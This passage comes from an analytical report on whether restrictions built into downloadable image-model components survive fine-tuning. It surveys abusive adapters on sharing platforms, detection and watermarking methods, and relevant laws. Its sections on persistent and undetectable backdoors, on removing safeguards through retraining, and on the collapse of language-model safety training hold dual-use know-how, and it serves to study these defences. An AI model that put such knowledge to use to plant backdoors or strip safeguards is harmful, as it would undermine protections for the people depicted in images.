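The second term arises because the noisy image contains some of the noise that W has to predict. After perfect erasure the first term is zero in C, which leaves

−2√(1 − α_t) P_C

This expression does not depend on the new images. The added noise has components in every direction, including the erased ones, so training on any images starts to restore the missing part of W.

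Suppose α_t is 0.75 and the developer erased one direction. The gradient there has size 2 × √0.25 = 1, whatever the new pictures show. Where the weight ends up does depend on them. If their variance in that direction is λ, and is unrelated to their variation in other directions, the best weight is

w = √(1 − α_t) / (α_tλ + 1 − α_t)

This is 0.5/0.325, or about 1.54, if λ is 0.1, and 0.5/3.25, or about 0.15, if λ is 4.

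### The two published bounds

Suriyakumar and colleagues did not use this direct calculation. They proved lower bounds that involve S, the set of directions spanned by the gradients from the fine-tuning examples. The first bound concerns the pull towards the erased directions:

‖P_C∇L‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α_t) · √γ

Here ∇L is the gradient and γ is the smallest eigenvalue of P_S P_C P_S, a measure of overlap between 0 and 1. The second concerns ΔW, the resulting change in the weights:

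‖P_CΔW‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α_t) · √γ / (α_tλ_max + 1 − α_t)

where λ_max is the largest variance of the new images in any erased direction. In words, more overlap guarantees a stronger pull, and a given pull moves the weights further in directions where the new images vary little.

The first bound doesn't support the paper's conclusion that any non-zero overlap is enough to cause resurgence. Because γ is a smallest eigenvalue, it is zero unless every direction in S has a non-zero component in C. If the developer erased one direction and the fine-tuning gradients span two, some combination of those two is at right angles to the erased one. Then γ is zero, and the bound guarantees only that the gradient's size is at least zero. This is the normal case, because the added noise spreads the gradients over all directions.

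With the exact gradient, the pull towards C exists even without any overlap and is equally strong for all new images. The linear model therefore cannot explain why, in Suriyakumar and colleagues' own experiments with MACE, erased celebrities returned more after training on other celebrities than after training on objects.

The second bound is too large by a factor of two. In a model with one direction, γ is 1, and with λ at 0.1 the formula requires a change of at least 3.08, but the loss reaches its minimum after a change of 1.54. The main text omits a 2 that appears in the denominator in the appendix proof, and restoring it makes the bound match the exact answer. The proof also covers only a single gradient step of the ideal length, although the paper states the result for any update. Someone who trains briefly with a low learning rate can change the weight by much less than the bound.

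### How a returning weight affects the picture

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe low-variance directions as highly sensitive to reactivation, because the weight changes most there. But W predicts the noise that the program then removes, so a larger weight leaves less of the noisy value in the picture. The share that remains is 1 − √(1 − α_t)w. With α_t at 0.75, the example works out as follows.

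| Model | Weight in the erased direction | Share treated as picture |
|---|---|---|
| Erased, before fine-tuning | 0 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on images with variance 4 | 0.15 | 92% |
| Fine-tuned on images with variance 0.1 | 1.54 | 23% |
| Fine-tuned on images with no variance | 2 | 0% |

The last three rows agree with a formula in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025), which studies how linear denoisers learn. According to the formula, the best denoiser keeps a share λ/(λ + σ²) of each direction, where σ² is the variance of the noise relative to the image, one third in this case.

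A weight of zero therefore poorly represents an erased concept, because the model removes no noise in that direction. Under Wang and Pehlevan's equation for generating images, the random starting noise would remain in the finished picture. Fine-tuning on images that never vary in that direction produces the largest weight, and the model then generates images with no variation in that direction.

The best weight also depends only on the new images. If a linear model trains for long enough, its outputs will vary in the erased direction as much as those images do, regardless of what it could draw before the erasure. This is ordinary learning rather than resurgence, because the model has nowhere to store anything that the new images do not contain.

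The results differ early in training. The weight's first small step from zero is the same for all images, and the weight then approaches its final value at a rate proportional to λ + σ². This approach is ten times faster for a variance of 4 than for 0.1. The weight therefore takes longest to converge when the variance is low, which is also when its final value is furthest from zero.

### Named concepts and stored knowledge

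The linear model has no text prompts, so it cannot represent a request for a particular person. Wang and Pehlevan proved that such a model learns only the mean and covariance of its training images, so two sets of photographs with the same mean and covariance would produce the same model even if they showed different people. Methods such as UCE break the link between a name and a picture, and the linear model also cannot show what happens when fine-tuning repairs that link.

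Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their analysis extends to nonlinear models. Wang and Pehlevan's results suggest caution in assuming it does. Their rule that high-variance features emerge first also held in one kind of nonlinear network, but many features emerged at nearly the same time in convolutional U-Nets, the type of network Stable Diffusion uses.

Small nonlinear networks offer a closer match to resurgence. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased one logical clause from such networks, then fine-tuned them on unrelated clauses to test whether this training revived the erased clause through more or less random changes or by reversing the erasure. The weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original edit, which suggests reversal.

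*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that erasing knowledge from a language model may make the model less likely to express it while leaving the underlying structure intact. Training on related text can then act on that structure. The theory covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, but developers who erase concepts from Stable Diffusion usually want to remove what it learned in its original training.

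Unrelated training might also damage a restriction that it does not affect at first. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, studied the safety training of language models. They assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights, that fine-tuning begins almost at right angles to them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path towards them. If c is the strength of that bending and δ the small initial overlap, the movement into the sensitive directions after time t is at least about

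(c/2)t² − δt

The damage grows with the square of this movement, so it grows as t⁴ once the first term dominates. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16.

This could explain why a safeguard seems stable and then fails suddenly, but the theorem applies only early in training and guarantees nothing until t exceeds 2δ/c. It also assumes the bending rather than proving that it happens. In the paper's experiments, a measure of overlap with the sensitive directions separated most of the harmful training sets from the harmless ones when the researchers retrained all the weights, but not clearly when they used LoRA. Another study, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), found that safety training left the relevant geometry flatter than before, which fits poorly with the idea that safety occupies unusually sharp directions.

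### Networks that gradient descent cannot change

Whether a trained response lasts depends partly on the shape of the loss. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proved that a backdoor fades if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards like a bowl with a single lowest point. A finite number of fine-tuning steps on clean data then brings the model as close as desired to the one that clean training would have produced. The linear image model has this kind of loss, but deep networks generally do not.

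Goldwasser and colleagues constructed the opposite case. They call a network *persistent* for a loss ℓ if

∇ℓ(w) = 0

where w is the list of all its weights. With a gradient of zero, gradient descent leaves the network exactly as it was.

They prove that for any network there is another with the same outputs that is persistent for every loss. To build it, the developer places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can alter only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. A small change to a weight in the voting unit also has no effect, because the three copies normally agree. Every entry in the gradient is therefore zero. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper, and it keeps any backdoor in the original, whether harmful or protective.

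The proof relies on threshold units, which output either 0 or 1. Gradient descent can't usefully train such units even without the three copies, because a tiny change in a weight almost never flips the output. Image generators use units that respond gradually, and they predict noise as continuous values, so the majority vote does not directly apply to them.

The guarantee also covers only changes to one weight at a time. That is enough to make the gradient zero, but changing two copies at once can change the vote. The theorem does not cover adding random noise throughout the file or deleting many weights.

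The greatest drawback for a shared component is that everything in it becomes permanent. Users could not teach the network a new face or style, which is a common reason to download a base model. Training a LoRA adapter on the frozen matrices would not help, because the adapter's gradient is calculated from theirs and is also zero. Users who wanted to customise the model would have good reason to choose another.

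### Backdoors with secret triggers

Goldwasser and colleagues also argue informally that one kind of backdoor can survive while the rest of the network continues to learn. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The network contains a checking circuit that determines the output when an input carries a valid signature. Nobody without the key can produce one, so ordinary training examples never activate the circuit. If the circuit is built from suitable units, its gradients are then zero and training does not change it.

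A protective backdoor cannot rely on this, because users know its triggers and can include them in their training data. The argument might still apply to fine-tuning that isn't meant to remove the restriction, if the restriction occupied a separate circuit that stayed inactive until a forbidden word appeared. THEMIS and LoRAShield have no such circuit, because both put the restriction in numbers that the model also uses for ordinary prompts.

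The same paper describes backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who can inspect all the weights, but leaves open whether they can survive gradient descent. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built one of these backdoors but did not test whether it survives. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a newer construction, which puts the backdoor in a random first layer that is assumed to stay frozen. The backdoor therefore survives training of the later layers by assumption, and the proof does not cover a downloader who retrains the first layer.

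### Users who rebuild or replace the component

Even a model file whose restrictions persist perfectly can be used to generate training data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, using only the model's outputs. Their example is a program that adds numbers but makes some errors. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and adds the results. Repeating this with different values of u and taking the most common answer avoids errors tied to particular inputs.

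The proofs cover tasks in which the correct answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a shallow decision tree or a polynomial. Nobody has shown that turning prompts into pictures is such a task. But the approach leaves the original weights unchanged, so making those weights immune to gradient descent would not prevent it.

A less extreme defence makes training difficult rather than impossible. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced one called SpecDef in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. It rescales some of a model's matrices and adds others to compensate. The outputs stay nearly the same, but the loss becomes so steep that normal training steps make the model break down. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 205 prompts that all produced nudity in the original model. After erasure with ESD and retraining on explicit material, an average of 119 images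 contained nudity. The figure was 62 with IMMA and zero with SpecDef.

Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on their own method and a broad class of similar ones. An attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, with extra work that grows in proportion to the model's size. The defender can make the loss steeper, but the attacker's extra work grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier used to steepen it. Raising that multiplier from 10,000 to 100 million would roughly double the extra work.

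This analysis excludes anyone who can train a model from scratch or on the protected model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem on persistence does not cover these users either, because a zero gradient in one network does not limit the training of another. The linear model also excludes them, since it describes a single matrix trained under one loss. A user who loads an unrestricted base model, or trains a new embedding on pictures from a protected one, starts with different weights, so none of these theorems applies.

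## Observed practice on model-sharing platforms and the rules that apply

No published evidence shows a platform building content restrictions into the components that people download. Civitai comes closest, but it uses its embedded restriction in the image generator it runs. In an April 2024 press release, Civitai announced that SPMs, the small erasing adapters Lyu and colleagues devised, could remove the concept of children from existing models. A model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children would then be unable to combine the two. The company described its tests as promising but gave no figures.

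Civitai's public instructions warn that loading an SPM as an ordinary adapter disables the software that adjusts its strength to each prompt, so the SPM affects unrelated concepts more. The merged SPMs that Civitai uses probably have the same drawback. Neither document mentions adding SPMs to downloadable files. There is also no sign that any platform edits uploaded adapters with LoRAShield or asks creators to add protective backdoors.

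The published methods may not suit most of the adapters in circulation. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large, unnamed platform. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. Only 4.0% of the adapters were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model used in most tests of LoRAShield, while 68.7% were for versions of Flux. Where the rank was known, 1.7% had a rank of 128, the rank of every adapter in LoRAShield's tests, and 73% had a rank of 16 or less, which leaves less room for both a subject and a restriction. About a fifth changed only feed-forward and projection layers, so LoRAShield, which edits attention layers, might need adapting to work on them.

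### What surveys have found

Early research concentrated on Civitai. In 2024, Wei and colleagues studied abusive models there, especially those for deepfakes and sexual content, and the images people made with them. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), creators of such material often became more prominent on the site. A later and larger count in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* found that 33,804 of 221,304 files on Civitai (15.27%) were flagged as depicting real people, as reported by Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*.

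Most of these files are adapters. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 80% of Civitai's "Celebrity" models had a LoRA tag, and that deepfake models multiplied after the release of Flux in August 2024.

The broadest survey is in *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), which searched eight platforms for image models whose descriptions advertised a harmful use. It found 23,947, of which 95% were LoRA adapters and the rest full models. The survey excluded word embeddings, the kind of component THEMIS protects, so it does not show how people misuse them.

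Wang and colleagues combined the policies of seven platforms and treated a use as harmful if any of them prohibited or restricted it, so the total can include models that broke no rule on the platform hosting them. The largest category, sexualised poses and camera angles, contained 17,499 models, but only three of the platforms restricted it, and Civitai was not one of them. The total also counts different versions and copies of a model separately. In a check of 500 models against human judgement, about 12% of the AI classifier's labels were wrong, and it missed about 6% of the labels it should have assigned.

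Some categories are small but much more serious. The classifier labelled 1,105 models as sexualising minors and 935 as deepfakes of real people. According to their descriptions, 16 of the deepfake models were trained on pictures from the social media accounts of the person depicted.

Descriptions are only an indirect guide to what a model can do, so Wang and colleagues also generated images with 170 of the specialised models and 18 of their base models. An AI judge scored the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07, while the specialised models averaged 3.42 on prompts matching their advertised purpose, or 3.49 with their trigger words. The specialised models were only slightly more harmful because the base models already produced a lot of harmful content, and restricting the specialised models alone would not change that.

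### Moderation by description and report

All seven platforms with published policies prohibit or restrict deepfakes of real people. To enforce such rules on downloadable files, platforms rely heavily on the uploader's description, tags, trigger words and sample images, and on reports from users.

*Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) gives Civitai's own account of its moderation from November 2024 to January 2025. The child-safety organisation Thorn published the report without checking the company's figures. For images made on its website, Civitai filtered prompts and scanned the results with detectors it rated as 75% to 80% accurate. Staff reviewed whatever these systems flagged. Since joining Thorn's programme in April 2024, the company had detected 252,511 prompts that broke its rules, or 0.027% of all requests, and confirmed 178 AI-generated images of child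 sexual abuse.

None of this scanning covers what people do with a downloaded model. Civitai described a system for users to report models, which required evidence that the model had produced the forbidden content. The company received 11,048 reports of violations involving models. When it confirmed a problem, it removed the model and added its hash, a short code calculated from the file, to a list that blocks future uploads. An ordinary hash matches only exact copies, so it would not recognise a model after further training, but Portnoff does not say which kind of hash Civitai uses.

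Model descriptions often have too little detail to be useful. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, only 21% of adapters came with a detailed training record. Another 45% came with little more than the base model, training length and one trigger word. Even a complete record can mislead, because the uploader controls it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) warned that users could hide a model's purpose through the way they trained it, and that this would be difficult even for companies with more resources than Civitai.

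Obvious signs of hidden abilities were rare in the survey. Of the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, 22 combined a rare trigger word with training designed to keep the model's behaviour normal when the word was absent. This is only weak evidence that hidden abilities are rare, because anyone hiding one could leave out the records.

Keyword searches can overcount abusive models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for coded terms associated with abusive images and found more than 29,000 models, but cautions that a matching term does not confirm what a model is for.

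### Copies that outlast removal

Removing a file from one platform often leaves copies elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that platforms themselves had mirrored 40.76% of the models in their survey. One archive site, which publishes no content policy, listed 8,318 of them, all from other platforms. They also found that 11.99% of models remained available after their original platform banned them. The paper's abstract and introduction differ on whether this is a share of all the models or only those on the archive, so it could mean about 2,900 models or about 1,000.

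In April 2025, the archive added a large number of models from Civitai the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new policy influenced developers' choice of platform. But the archive copies other sites' listings, so its operators or volunteers may have added many of these models. The number of newly created harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

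*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, found that 98.7% of the sexual models that users shared there came through a single archive. Of the models shared through that archive, 63.0% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available. The paper concludes that platforms should focus on stopping harmful models before they are published.

If a platform started editing adapters today, archives would still have the older, unedited files.

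### Reading an adapter's weights

A platform could inspect an adapter's weights instead of trusting its description. Africa and colleagues developed a way to do this without generating any images, which is essential when checking for child abuse material because making the images may itself be illegal.

Their method starts from a simplified description of an adapter that has learned one subject:

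ΔW = γ · w · aᵀ

Here ΔW is the adapter's change to a weight matrix, and γ is the strength of that change. The vector a represents the cue that activates the change, and the vector w represents what the change adds to the image. Singular value decomposition, which LoRAShield uses to shrink its edited adapters, recovers the direction of w regardless of the strength or cue. Africa and colleagues collect this direction from each cross-attention layer and train a simple classifier on the collected directions.

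They trained adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, rather than using abusive adapters, and tested whether the classifier could tell the three groups apart. Its average AUC was 0.993. It also did not confidently assign an age group to any of 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures.

Zero errors in 627 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%. That could mean about 300 false alarms in a collection the size of the one surveyed, so people would still have to review what the classifier flagged.

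Subjects were harder to detect when the adapter showed a person of a particular age only in response to a trigger word, and the average AUC fell to 0.83. Chance level for AUC is 0.5, but the paper uses 0.33, which is the chance of guessing one of three groups correctly. The score is therefore less impressive than the paper's comparison suggests, though still useful. Detection remained strong for children, at 0.96, and was weakest for youths, at 0.68.

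Simple tampering with the file had little effect on detection. Adding random noise as large as the weights lowered the AUC for age from 0.992 to 0.985. Africa and colleagues found two other ways to evade detection that worked moderately well, and they withheld the details.

The classifier's main limitation is that it detects children as subjects, not abuse. An adapter that a parent trained on family photographs might look much like the child adapters in the test. Nobody has shown that the method can recognise the combination of children and sexual content. Africa and colleagues also did not test adapters that change only the text encoder, or stacked or repeatedly fine-tuned adapters. Each base model needs its own classifier.

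### Finding a concept that the uploader did not disclose

Qiu and colleagues address a different problem, in which a moderator has an adapter and its base model but does not know what the adapter depicts. Their system, SCOPE, first searches for words whose encodings match the inputs to which the adapter responds most strongly. This step requires no images. SCOPE then generates pictures from the most promising prompts, with and without the adapter, and selects a prompt whose results are consistent and clearly due to the adapter. The moderator can then decide whether the pictures break the rules.

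The researchers tested SCOPE on parts of a collection of 164 adapters, 48 from public platforms and 116 they had trained themselves. One test checked whether SCOPE's pictures matched the adapter's real subject and did not match one other subject. Precision and recall were both 98%, which would fit a test of 51 adapters with one false match and one missed match. Telling a subject apart from one alternative is much easier than identifying it among thousands of people.

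Meaningless trigger words made the task harder. Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between SCOPE's pictures and the real subject, with 0.3 as the limit for a match. The average distance rose from 0.129 with readable triggers to 0.252 with meaningless ones. For invented people on SDXL, it reached 0.358, above that limit.

SCOPE's designers also trained adapters to weaken the signal it uses. Of the adapters that could still draw their subject, 4% escaped detection. This is encouraging, but the designers were testing their own system and tried only one fixed attack.

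SCOPE currently works with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which accounted for 22.5% of the adapters in Africa and colleagues' survey. It searches only short English terms and looks for a single main subject, so it could miss an adapter's second purpose. Qiu and colleagues warn that failing to find a hidden concept does not prove an adapter harmless. SCOPE is also unsuitable for suspected child abuse material because it generates pictures.

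Both systems identify what an adapter adds to a model, but not whether a restriction is still intact. For example, an adapter of a woman's face would probably have the same main subject before and after someone removed its LoRAShield edit. To check the restriction, a platform would have to compare the file with the original or test forbidden prompts.

### Marks that identify a component

An ownership mark, or watermark, identifies a component but does not restrict it.

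*LoRA-Key* gives each creator a small watermark adapter, which the creator adds to every adapter they publish. Pictures made with those adapters contain a hidden 48-bit message. If an unmarked picture has a one-half chance of matching each bit, at least 41 of the 48 must match to keep the chance of a false identification below one in a million.

In tests, the decoder recovered about 98% of the watermark's bits on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 91% to 94% on three fine-tuned versions of that model, and 94% when five adapters were in use together. Training the watermark took almost five hours, but adding it to another adapter took about two minutes. The paper describes the mark as robust to fine-tuning, but this was tested by moving the marked adapter to base models that others had fine-tuned, not by retraining the adapter itself.

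Replaceable parts are a concern for watermarks as well as restrictions. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *AquaLoRA* that a user can remove a watermark in the image decoder by loading a clean decoder. They put theirs in the denoising network and recovered about 95% of the watermark's bits on average across 25 customised models from Civitai. They report that an attacker who removes the watermark by fine-tuning also loses some of the model's customisation.

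Marks could help a creator prove that someone had copied a file, or help a platform trace a harmful picture to a model. Tracing the picture to the person who made it would require a different mark in each download, as in the earlier scheme for word embeddings. Civitai had not used such marks on its own service by January 2025, and told Thorn that it was still exploring ways to mark the images its website generates.

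Wang and colleagues found four creators who had improvised a defense against re-uploading by filling the descriptions of 12 models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases. The unusual text makes copies easy to find through a search engine and may cause strictly moderated platforms to remove them. But anyone who re-uploads a model can delete the phrases, because they appear only in the description.

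### Who the law holds responsible

A harmful picture may involve the developer of the base model, someone who modified it, a website that hosted the modified model and the person who made the picture. Software projects and online services that use the model may also be involved. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used models from their survey, and two companies that offered 3,930 of the models as online services.

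The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals most directly with developers. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and follow a copyright policy. They must also write technical documentation, though most open-source models are exempt. None of these rules requires developers to limit what a model can draw.

The Act also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Stable Diffusion 2.0 would fall below that threshold, since its training took less than a tenth as many.

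A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 calls for developers of systemic-risk models to use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. Of these rules, it comes closest to requiring lasting safeguards. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2026. EU legislators have also worked on amendments to ban AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse images, so the 2024 text is an incomplete guide to current EU requirements.

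People who modify a model rarely take on a developer's duties under the Act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training a hobbyist's LoRA adapter takes far less, so someone could remove a restriction from a base model without taking on these duties.

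The UK has instead targeted image generators designed to make child abuse images. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying one, with a maximum sentence of five years. This covers a person who modifies an ordinary model for that purpose, and could cover a host that knowingly supplies the result. The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do, so a general-purpose model would not qualify merely because it lacked a safeguard. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can produce such images, which developers had found hard to do legally.

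The main US federal law for hosts is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms built around user content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. This duty could cover a sample picture on a model's page, but it does not clearly cover a file of weights, because the file is not itself a picture.

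State law can go further. California's AB 621, signed in October 2025, lets victims sue people who knowingly or recklessly help others create or share sexual deepfakes. It can also apply to companies that keep supplying a deepfake pornography service after receiving evidence of what it does. Whether the law applies to sites that host adapters will depend on how courts read it, and on how far federal protection for websites that host other people's content extends to model files.

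The user who makes or publishes an image is in principle the easiest person to hold responsible. British law already prohibits making or possessing realistic AI-generated images of child abuse. But investigators may struggle to identify a user who generated an image at home.

| Rule | Requires a safeguard at release? | Requires it to last? | Acts against distribution or use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024 text), general-purpose models | Only for models with systemic risk | Not expressly; the voluntary code mentions fine-tuning attacks | Separate rules require people to label deepfakes |
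| UK Crime and Policing Bill (2025) | No | No | Yes, including making, adapting and possessing the model |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | No | No | Yes, for publishing images and failing to remove them |
| California AB 621 (2025) | No | No | Yes, including knowingly or recklessly helping others |

### The case for and against building restrictions in

Supporters of embedded restrictions can argue that many people who try to make forbidden pictures make little effort. Civitai's service displayed 1,262,555 warnings in response to suspicious prompts. The company did not report how many people gave up, but the number suggests that many users type a request and see what happens. A restriction inside a downloaded file would stop some of them, with little work for a platform that can edit an adapter in seconds.

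A restriction could also help to establish intent. Someone whose model produces a naked picture of a real person might say it was an accident, but that would be harder to believe if they had retrained the model to remove a restriction against such pictures.

The restriction is a weaker deterrent if one capable person can remove it for everyone else. The models in Wang and colleagues' survey averaged about 8,800 downloads each. One group of 668 models advertised a custom-model service that had completed 914 commissions, and Civitai has let users post paid requests for particular kinds of AI-generated content. A casual user who cannot retrain an adapter may be able to download or buy an unrestricted one. *Deepfakes on Demand* suggests banning the small group of developers who create many of the harmful models, which would address this supply more directly.

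Built-in restrictions could also give false assurance. A woman who would never publish an ordinary adapter of her face might publish a protected one because she believes nobody can use it for pornography. If the restriction fails, she is worse off than if the platform had offered no protection. A platform might likewise reduce its moderation of files it had labelled as safe. Platforms could reduce this risk by telling creators which modifications they had tested and how often the restriction failed.

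Restrictions can also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Some methods make a model worse at learning permitted subjects, and harmless prompts may trigger a protective backdoor. Rules also vary between places, but a restriction built into a model file applies wherever the file is used. An artist who draws nude adults may be following the law and their platform's rules, but a base model with all nudity erased would still prevent the work. The artist would then have a legitimate reason to remove the restriction, and people with worse intentions could use any version the artist shared. A narrow restriction, such as one against sexual images of a particular person, gives lawful users much less reason to remove it.
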